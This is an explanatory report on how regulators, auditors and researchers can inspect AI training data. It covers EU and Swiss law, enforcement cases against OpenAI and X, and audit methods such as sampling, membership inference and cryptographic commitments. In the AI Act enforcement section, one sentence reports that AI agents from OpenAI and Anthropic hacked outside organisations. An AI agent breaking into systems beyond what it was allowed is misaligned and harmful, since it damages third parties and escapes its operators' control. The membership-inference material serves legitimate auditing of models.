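| AI Office, information | Articles 53 and 91 AI Act | To assess whether a provider complies | Technical documentation and necessary additional information | Article 78 AI Act |
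| AI Office, evaluation | Article 92 AI Act | If that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | The model, including source code and weights | Article 78 AI Act |
| Market surveillance authority | Article 74 AI Act | Where its tasks concerning high-risk systems require it | Training, validation and testing datasets | Article 78 AI Act |
| Body protecting fundamental rights | Article 77 AI Act | Where its mandate requires it | Information and documents, through the market surveillance authority | Article 78 AI Act |
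| Swiss commissioner | Articles 49 and 50 FADP | If there are sufficient signs of a breach | Information, documents and personal data, and access to premises | Official secrecy |

### Data protection authorities

Data protection authorities have the broadest access. Under Article 58(1) GDPR, they can audit a developer, order it to provide information, and obtain access to all the personal data they need for their tasks. They can also enter its premises and examine its computers, subject to national procedural law. These powers cover a web corpus because it contains personal data. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

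A developer can hardly refuse an authority's request for training data by calling its corpus a trade secret. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, point to *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, in which the Court of Justice rejected blanket claims of secrecy against a person's right of access. An authority has to weigh secrecy against access case by case, and it must see the information first to do so. Margoni and King also doubt that a corpus assembled from public sources fits the legal definition of a trade secret well.

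### The Italian fine against OpenAI

In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, provisionally stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It lifted the ban in April on conditions, including a public notice for people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data might be in the training data.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) reports that the authority gathered its evidence through two requests for information. OpenAI replied that over 99 per cent of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl. It said it could not exclude personal information in advance because the model needed that information to learn how language works and to answer questions. When the Garante asked whether software identified names, places and dates in the text, OpenAI referred to its general answer about safeguards.

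The Garante could have demanded samples of the corpus to check these statements, since the provision it used also covers access to the data. But its main charge about training was that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a lawful ground before training began, which did not depend on what the corpus contained. The first draft of OpenAI's impact assessment dated from February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch, and its assessment of legitimate interest had no date. OpenAI answered that the GDPR had not applied to it before the launch. In November 2024 the Garante fined it €15 million for this and other breaches and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

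The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante was the wrong authority to take it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment in February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were under way. The court held that the case belonged to the Irish authority from then on. The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. The court rejected this argument because an authority would then have to examine the merits of a case to find out whether it was competent to hear it.

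Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "one fine, zero survivors". Its claim that the ruling overturned the substance of the decision is misleading, because the court did not examine OpenAI's other nine objections and so left open whether OpenAI had a lawful ground for training.

### The Irish inquiry into Grok

In the summer of 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission intervened against the platform X for using its users' data to train xAI's model Grok. According to Out-Law News, X promised never to use EU users' data for this purpose again and deleted the data it had already processed.

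In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used European users' public posts to train the Grok models. The inquiry covers only posts controlled by X's Irish company, which are a subset of Grok's training data, so even a decision against X would not settle whether xAI may train on a page like Ms K.'s from another website. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a second inquiry in February 2026, but it concerns sexualised images made with Grok, not its training data.

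The Data Protection Commission also supervises AI through regular contact with companies, which it reviews in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). This can be quicker than an inquiry. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training on information about other people that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered, and X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). But an informal request produces no reasoned decision from which other developers or the people concerned could learn what the authority found.

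### Whether the AI Office can see the corpus

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, and it acts through the AI Office. A national authority that distrusts a provider's public summary can ask the Commission to act but cannot itself investigate under those rules.

The AI Office can start with the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. *Annex XI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists its contents, including the type and provenance of the data, how the provider obtained, selected and filtered them, and the number of data points. This goes further than the public summary. The documentation might state that the provider removed telephone numbers from forum pages, but it would not include Ms K.'s page.

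If the documentation is not enough, the AI Office can request any additional information it needs to assess compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may next evaluate the model if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access it may request, including source code, weights and the computers that host the model. Access can extend to everything the provider's employees can use. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

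Article 92 probably does not allow the AI Office to search the whole training corpus. Neither the Act nor the regulation mentions the corpus in this context, though the AI Office could argue that the list is open and that some employees can read the corpus. Article 92 concerns access to the model, and a finished model runs without its corpus. Article 74 expressly names training datasets, which suggests that the legislators would have named them in Article 92 too if they had meant to include them. The better reading is that the AI Office can use Article 91 to demand particular lists or extracts when it needs them to check a specific duty, for instance to verify that a provider's list of scraped domains is accurate.

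Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if their turnover is below €500 million. It can fine them for breaching their duties, withholding information or refusing access to the model. The Commission says it starts with technical discussions with providers and may use its formal powers if these are not sufficient.

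The European Commission's most prominent requests so far concern security. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. The August questions about copyright compliance relate more closely to training data, but they did not involve inspecting a corpus.

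### Datasets of high-risk systems

Market surveillance authorities are national bodies that check whether products comply with EU law. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they have full access to the training, validation and testing datasets of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, where necessary for their tasks. They can obtain source code only after other checks have failed or proved insufficient. The AI Act thus protects a company's code more strictly than its datasets, even though the datasets are what contain other people's personal data. For some systems used in policing, migration and justice, the market surveillance authority is the data protection authority or a similarly independent body.

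Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with a tool built on another company's language model. The authority can inspect the CVs the tool's provider used to train it. The web corpus used to train the language model is harder to obtain because the other company holds it. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the authority can ask the AI Office for information it lacks about the model, and the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority cannot obtain the corpus through this request if the AI Office cannot demand it.

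The AI Office has stronger powers when the same company develops both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added these powers to the Act in Article 75a. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the AI Office can in these cases use the powers of a market surveillance authority, including access to the datasets of high-risk systems. It can also carry out inspections, examine data on any medium and take copies. The inspection power is not limited to high-risk systems, so it may be the best way to obtain the corpus behind a chatbot. However, the data must be relevant to a suspected breach of the rules for the system, and officials can enter only premises in the EU. They would depend on remote access for a corpus stored in the United States.

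Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have indirect access to training data. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, as amended (artificialintelligenceact.eu), they request information and documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider if necessary. The article does not mention datasets. If the documents do not show whether a high-risk system has infringed someone's rights, the body can ask for a technical test, for example to check whether a ranking tool marks down applicants who mention an illness. Data protection authorities can also use Article 77, but they keep their more direct powers under the GDPR.

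### The Swiss commissioner

The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner opens an investigation if there are sufficient signs that someone is breaching data protection rules (Article 49 FADP). He can decline to investigate minor breaches. The company or federal body under investigation must give him the information and documents he needs. If it does not cooperate, he can order access to premises, records and personal data, question witnesses and commission expert reports (Article 50). A private person who deliberately refuses to cooperate or gives false information can receive a criminal fine of up to 250,000 francs.

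A public authority could rebuild most of the Apertus training corpus with the published scripts. It would need its powers mainly to obtain what ETH Zurich and EPFL have not released, such as the deletion requests they received and what they did about them. With a closed model from abroad, it would depend on the developer's cooperation or on help from a foreign authority.

### When an authority may order deletion

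Under Article 58(2)(g) GDPR, a data protection authority can order a controller to erase personal data. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in a Hungarian case (C-46/23) that an authority may order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if the data subject has not requested it.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 describes how far such an order can go for AI. An authority may require the developer to erase the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully. If this is impossible, the authority may order the developer to delete the whole dataset, the model, or both, if that is proportionate. It can consider whether the developer could remedy the breach in another way, such as retraining. If a developer had wrongly scraped one patients' forum, for example, deleting that forum's pages from the corpus would be enough. To order the deletion of the model, the authority would need more justification,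 including good reason to think that the model contains personal data. If the developer shows that the model is anonymous, the EDPB accepts that unlawful training should not affect the model's later use. An authority that shared Hamburg's view of language models could therefore hardly order a developer to delete one.

Authorities can also limit or ban processing, which is quicker and easier to reverse. Garante Privacy (2026) reports that it did this in early 2025 with the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, for the data of Italian users. The Rome judgment is a good argument for trying a ban first, because it came sixteen months after the Garante's decision and a court cannot undo the deletion of a model as it can a fine.

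Article 51 FADP gives the Swiss commissioner similar powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and in urgent cases it can keep one off the market before opening formal proceedings. For AI systems, the product safety rules to which Article 75a refers even allow a product to be destroyed or made unusable. None of these AI Act measures targets the corpus, so a provider that withdraws a model from the European market can keep the data and train another model on them unless a data protection authority intervenes.

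### The authority's own copies

When an authority copies Ms K.'s page, it also copies the remark about her health, and data protection law applies to that copy. National authorities in the EU are subject to the GDPR, the AI Office to the separate regulation for EU institutions, and the Swiss commissioner to the FADP. Under Article 4(9) GDPR, an authority conducting a particular inquiry is not a "recipient" of data, so the developer need not name it when Ms K. asks who has received her data. The same provision requires the authority to comply with the data protection rules that apply to the purpose of its processing.

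Article 78 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows authorities carrying out inspections to request only strictly necessary data, and requires them to secure the data and delete them once they are no longer needed. The European Commission also requires its outside experts to commit to confidentiality and maintain security measures. Under Recital 31 GDPR, official requests should likewise not cover an entire filing system.

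An authority seldom needs the whole corpus. To investigate a person's complaint, officials can watch the developer search for that person's name and telephone number, and take only the matching pages. To test a filter meant to remove telephone numbers, they can draw a random sample of 10,000 pages. If 120 of them contain a telephone number, the true share in the corpus is very probably between 1.0 and 1.4 per cent. Officials can run this test by remote access and keep the counts and a few redacted examples as evidence.

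They may have to keep that evidence for years, because the company can challenge the decision in court. The company also needs access to the file to defend itself. In AI Act proceedings, the Commission can allow only named outside lawyers and experts to see unredacted documents, and in exceptional cases it can withhold or redact a document. If the case does not depend on who Ms K. is, blacking out her name before her page enters the file would be safer still.

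Authorities can also find it hard to share information with each other. The AI Office may use what it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. If its officials found health records in a corpus, they could not simply forward them to the Irish authority for a GDPR case. The Irish authority could request the records under Article 77, though it is unclear how this fits with the restriction on the AI Office. It could also demand them directly from the developer.

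The AI Office can also order a company to retain data that the Office needs for an investigation. If Ms K. requested erasure of her page while such an order covered it, the developer could keep the page to comply with the order but, as with evidence in a lawsuit, could not use it for training.

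## Inspecting training data as an independent auditor or researcher

No EU or Swiss law gives independent auditors and researchers a general right to inspect the data used to train an AI model. Article 15 GDPR gives people access only to data about themselves, and only public authorities can demand more. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research and most testing before a product reaches the market. Neither exemption requires developers to show their training data to anyone.

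An independent auditor or researcher who wants to inspect training data that isn't public needs the developer's agreement or, for a few very large services, a successful request under the Digital Services Act. The GDPR applies in both cases, because reading a page about an identifiable person counts as processing their personal data.

### Auditing under contract or independently

A developer can hire an audit firm, for example to count the telephone numbers left in its training data after filtering. If the firm acts only on the developer's instructions, it is a processor under Article 28 GDPR and needs no legal basis of its own. The contract must require the firm to keep the data confidential and secure, and to delete or return the data when the work ends.

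Working as the developer's processor is the simplest route legally, but it limits the auditor's independence. The developer decides what the auditor investigates and can forbid it from publishing the findings. The contract can leave technical choices to the auditor, such as how to draw a sample. An auditor that decides what to investigate and which personal data it needs becomes a controller.

A university or consumer organisation that sets its own questions is a controller from the start. It needs a lawful ground, usually legitimate interest, and an exception for any health data. The EDPB says in its draft guidelines on research that private bodies can also rely on a public-interest task if a law covers their activities. The developer also needs a lawful ground for giving the researchers access to the data. If the project is genuine research, the developer can often rely on the same ground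 it used to collect the data originally.

Researchers cannot avoid the duty to inform people by having the developer run the analysis. The EDPB considers that a controller must inform people even if only its processor can access their data. A university that designs the analysis could therefore have to inform people whose pages it never sees. The university and the developer should record who is responsible for what, so that those people know whom to contact.

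A person whose page is in an auditor's sample may not be able to insist on being left out. According to the EDPB, researchers can reject an objection if they need the data for a task in the public interest, including where their legitimate interest coincides with a public one. But an auditor seldom needs any particular page and could draw another, unless so many people object that the sample is no longer representative.

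### Vetted access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, can require companies to give researchers data, but it applies only to very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission designates these services once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks or the company's measures against them. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list these risks, which include illegal content, harm to elections and negative effects on fundamental rights such as data protection. They also describe two kinds of access.

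| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whatever is publicly accessible on the service | Data the company does not publish |
| Applicants | Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations | Researchers at a research organisation, after vetting |
| Where to apply | The company | A national authority, the Digital Services Coordinator |
| Conditions | Independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, data security, and a need for the data | The same, plus free publication of the results |

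ChatGPT now falls under these rules because the Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission also designated the discussion site Reddit and the games platform Roblox. The companies have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so researchers cannot yet use Article 40 to obtain data from OpenAI. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a summary of the law updated in October, records no later changes to the list. Models without a designated service, such as Apertus, remain outside Article 40.

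It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, whereas an ordinary chat may not search the web. They argue that the chat function may still count as a related system whose risks OpenAI has to assess. They think this assessment could also cover training data, which affect the quality of the information people receive.

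Even so, researchers might not get to see the corpus. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the Commission's detailed rules on access define "data". Companies take the word to mean aggregated, anonymised datasets they have defined in advance. A researcher who wants training documents would have to show why a study of a systemic risk requires them. A study of whether ChatGPT discloses private people's illnesses might qualify, but general curiosity about its training data would not.

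OpenAI could not refuse access merely because the corpus is commercially valuable. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency treats commercial considerations as a reason to change the form of access, for instance by adding security requirements, but not as an automatic ground for refusal. Companies should publish catalogues of the data they hold, but researchers may ask for data the catalogues omit.

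The vetting procedure has produced little so far. The coordinator in the company's home country, usually Ireland, should decide on an application within 80 working days. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). There was still no approval in mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), Bruns's notes on a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS.

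Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote earlier that month that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. This is hard to reconcile with Weller's account. AlgorithmWatch described only a request, made in the first week of the new rules. AlgorithmWatch asked how many people still visit websites after a search, so the request would not have given it access to any training data.

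Applicants face demanding conditions. Bruns lists a data management plan, a data protection impact assessment, compliance with international security standards and a separate application for each platform. Researchers based outside the EU, for example in Switzerland, can also apply. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), a team reports that it applied on the day the portal opened in October 2025 and was rejected in February. It failed five of seven criteria, including proof of its status, its independence from commercial interests and its data security, although two members had taken part in a pilot project on such requests.

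The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) have no section on researchers' access, so applicants have to work out which data protection requirements apply from the general rules.

### Using sensitive data to detect bias

Auditors often want to know whether an AI system treats some groups worse than others. To find out, they may need special categories of personal data, such as data about people's health or religion.

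The AI Act permits some of this processing. Until July 2026, the permission covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private use. According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the change entered into force on 27 July. The newly included providers and deployers may process the data only when strictly necessary to detect or correct biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

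All of these conditions apply as well:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- the company limits re-use technically and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the company documents that access;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
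- its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

The European data protection authorities had asked the legislators to limit the permission clearly and to what is strictly necessary, according to National Law Review. The first condition alone rules out much of what an auditor might do with a web corpus. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its corpus portrays people with Ms K.'s illness as unreliable. It can remove the names before classifying the pages and get the same result, so it doesn't need to know that one page is about her. The permission is more useful for testing a tool that ranks real job applicants, where the tester has to link each person's result to a characteristic such as disability.

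Article 4a does little to help an outside auditor. An auditor is usually neither the provider nor the deployer, and the fourth condition excludes other parties. A firm working as the provider's processor could argue that it is not another party, because the GDPR's definition of a third party excludes processors. But Article 4a uses different wording, and nobody has settled the point. It would be safer for the provider's staff to run the auditor's analysis and hand over only the totals.

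A university that runs an open model such as Apertus in its daily work is a deployer and may be able to use the permission to test that system. The permission does not give it access to anyone else's corpus.

### A lawful inspection from question to report

Suppose a developer has agreed to let a university team measure how often a closed corpus contains remarks about the health of named private people. Before seeing any data, the team should write down its question, including what counts as a private person and as a remark about health. A precise question determines which data the team needs and makes it harder for the team to go looking for something embarrassing once it has access, or to drop a result the developer dislikes.

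The team then carries out a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires one if the processing is likely to pose a high risk, and it is reasonable to assume such a risk when people search for illnesses. The assessment should cover what happens if a team member recognises someone, and whether software could do part of the reading.

Next, the team works out the smallest sample that can answer the question. Let p be the true share of documents with such a remark. The probability that n random documents contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the team reads 3,000 documents and finds no case, it can calculate the highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence:

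(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If the team finds no cases in a random sample of 3,000 documents, it can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of documents, so a limit of 0.01 per cent takes 30,000 documents with no cases. If the team finds three cases in 3,000 documents, its estimate is 0.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.29 per cent.

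Even a low rate can mean many people, since 0.1 per cent of a billion-page corpus is a million pages. The calculation assumes that the readers notice every case. If they miss one in five, the upper limit rises from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent, so a second person should read some of the pages independently.

The sample also has to match the question. If forum pages make up 2 per cent of the corpus, 3,000 random documents will include about 60 of them. Finding no case among those 60 shows only that the rate on forums is below about 5 per cent. A team interested in forums should draw its whole sample from them. Ms K. cannot use a sample of this size to find out whether her own page is in the corpus, since the chance of drawing one particular page out of a billion is three in a million.

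The developer should not choose which documents the team inspects. It can deposit a hash of the numbered corpus with an independent party before the team generates random record numbers. If the developer then changes the selected records, the corpus will no longer match the hash.

The team reads the pages in a secure processing environment and cannot download them. Under the DSA, either the company or a third party may operate such an environment. A third party is better for an audit because the operator can see what the researchers are looking for. The DSA rules also bar companies from restricting the researchers' analysis software unless the coordinator's conditions provide for it, and a private contract could copy that rule.

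Only the results should leave the environment, and someone other than the person who read the data should check them first. The team reports totals, such as four pages out of 3,000. It should not quote the pages, because anyone could search the web for the wording. It should also merge very small groups, because a statement that the only case in Romansh concerned a village vet would identify her. If the team comes across Ms K.'s remark, it should not look her up, but it can give the developer the record number inside the environment so that the developer can delete the page.

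The record numbers and coding rules can stay in the environment for a limited time, so another team could repeat the count without anyone publishing any pages.

### Membership inference

Sometimes an auditor can query the model but not read its corpus. Membership inference is an attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version measures how surprising the model finds the text:

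Score = −(1/n) × sum of log p(token | preceding tokens)

This is the ordinary training loss, averaged over the n tokens of the text. A low score may mean that the text was in the training data, or that it is easy to predict, like a standard cookie notice. A stronger method trains several "shadow" models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the tested model resembles. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) traces this idea to Shokri and colleagues, who introduced membership inference.

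The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) found that these methods had limited success on the main training stage of large language models and worked much better on models fine-tuned on a smaller dataset. A large model is trained on each page only a few times, among billions of others, so a single page has little effect on it. Shadow models are rarely practical either, because few auditors could afford to train them and suitable comparison data are hard to assemble.

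*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) raises a problem that better statistics would not solve. Web text is so repetitive that a page can overlap heavily with the corpus without being in it. Someone may also have reworded a page before training, so that the corpus contains the sensitive information but not the original wording. If another user retold Ms K.'s story, a test of her own sentence could correctly come out negative even though the model had learned about her illness.

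Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that her page was in the training corpus, and she uses a test that flags 10 per cent of texts that were in the corpus and 1 per cent of those that were not. A positive result would raise the probability to 91 per cent, but a negative result would lower it only to 48 per cent, so she would learn almost nothing from it.

Even the 91 per cent depends on knowing how often the test raises a false alarm. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Jie Zhang and colleagues, which argued that membership inference attacks "cannot prove that a model was trained on your data". To measure the false alarm rate for Ms K.'s page, an auditor would need models trained in the same way but without that page. Auditors often use newer texts instead, which cannot have been in the corpus, but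 these also differ in topic and vocabulary, so the test may only be detecting that a text is old.

A website operator can prepare a test in advance by generating 1,000 random strings, publishing one on its site and keeping the other 999 secret. If a later model was not trained on the published string, the chance that it assigns that string a higher probability than all the others is one in 1,000. Such a result is therefore good evidence that the model was trained on the site or a copy of it. The test can't show whether a model was trained on an older page, such as one from 2011, that carried no such string.

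Researchers have therefore started to test whole collections by combining many weak signals. Suppose the scores of a forum's threads differ on average from those of comparable unseen threads by a twentieth of the usual variation between threads. This difference is too small to detect in a single thread, but averaging 10,000 independent threads reduces the random variation to a hundredth of its size, making the difference five times as large as the remaining noise. If the comparison threads really are comparable, the forum's operator could conclude that the developer probably used the forum, but Ms K. would still not know whether the developer used her own page.

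The fact that a record was in a model's training data can itself be sensitive. If a company has fine-tuned a model on a clinic's patient letters, proving that a letter about Ms K. was among them also proves that she was a patient. Auditors should treat such results as health data.

### Looking up a text without revealing it

A cooperating developer can offer a far more reliable check. It computes a hash for every passage in the corpus, and Ms K. compares the hash of her sentence with the list. However, anyone could test likely names and numbers against the list, as with the hashes planned for the Apertus filter. An encrypted lookup, known as private set intersection, prevents such guessing.

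In one common design, Ms K.'s software turns her sentence x into a number H(x), raises it to a secret power a and sends the result, H(x)ᵃ, to the developer. The developer raises this to its own secret power b and returns it. Her software then removes a, which leaves H(x)ᵇ, and looks for this number in a list the developer has computed in the same way from its corpus. The arithmetic is of a type in which nobody can feasibly work out the secret powers, so the developer never sees her sentence and she learns nothing about the rest of the list. Each guess requires a reply from the developer, so the developer can limit how many guesses each person gets.

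A match proves that the same passage is in the developer's list, but a single changed comma can prevent a match. Developers can reduce this problem by computing a number for every run of 50 tokens instead of every page. For 15 trillion tokens, at 32 bytes per number, the list would be about 480 terabytes. Keeping only a random 1 per cent of the numbers would reduce it to about five terabytes, and a complete copy of a 500-token page would still produce at least one match 99 per cent of the time. However, a short remark or a paraphrase would usually go undetected.

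The bigger weakness is that Ms K. cannot verify that the list covers the corpus actually used for training. A developer could leave out sources it would rather not discuss.

### Proving which corpus produced a model

Cryptography can partly close this gap. Before training, the developer commits to its corpus with a hash tree. It hashes every page, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one short code remains, which it publishes. Changing any page would change the code. The developer can later prove that a page belongs to the tree by showing about 30 intermediate hashes, even if the corpus has a billion pages. If the page hashes are in numerical order, it can also prove that a page is absent by showing the two neighbouring hashes that the missing one would fall between.

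This still does not link the corpus to the model. To establish that link, the developer can save copies of the model throughout training and let an auditor repeat some of the stages. If a repeated stage leads from one saved copy to the next, the developer probably used the data it claims. Suppose there are 1,000 stages and the developer secretly used other data in ten of them. An auditor who repeats 100 random stages has a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the undisclosed data affected only one stage, the chance is 10 per cent. Because computers round numbers differently, the auditor must also tolerate small deviations, which could easily hide the influence of one forum page.

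The auditor sees the training data in the repeated stages unless the work takes place inside protected hardware. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this exposure because it proves mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything about the inputs. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a committed corpus produced a particular set of weights. But computing such a proof takes many times as much work as the calculation itself, which is a severe obstacle when the training already costs millions.

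Neither technique shows what the pages contain or whether the developer collected them lawfully. A developer could have another model rewrite Ms K.'s page and then commit to the rewritten version. The proof would be valid and a search for her original page would correctly find nothing, so someone still has to read a sample of the pages.

### Whether supervised access is enough

Advocates of full public access argue that an inspection is not independent if the inspector needs permission. A developer can choose a friendly auditor, and an authority can reject an awkward question. The public then has to trust reported totals that it can't recalculate. People with full access also find errors that no one was looking for, which is difficult for a team that had to define its question in advance.

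Experience with online platforms supports part of this argument. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) mentions a collaboration between scientists and Meta. The collaboration's official independent observer concluded that regulation is needed to guarantee that research is independent. Some other platforms hinted at legal action against researchers. Platforms have also been restricting access to their data, partly to stop rival AI companies from training on that data, and these restrictions shut out researchers too.

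Defenders of supervised access reply that medical researchers check findings without publishing patients' records. A second team can repeat a count in the same secure environment, and an outsider can verify the deposited hash and the calculation. Publishing the corpus would let more people check the result, but it would also expose the personal data of Ms K. and millions of others, and nobody could take the copies back.

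The reply is convincing for questions with a countable answer, such as how many telephone numbers a filter missed. It holds only if the auditor chooses the sample, the developer cannot veto publication, and a rival team can get access on the same terms. A contract with the developer seldom guarantees all of this. Article 40 comes closer, because a public authority decides who gets access and the results must be freely available to the public.

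Supervised access is less suitable for open-ended exploration, or for experiments in which researchers retrain a model without one of its sources. Public corpora such as Dolma allow both, but researchers cannot use them to find out what the developer of a closed model did with its own data. For closed models, the case for supervised access also depends on a procedure through which no vetted researcher had yet gained access by mid-September 2026.
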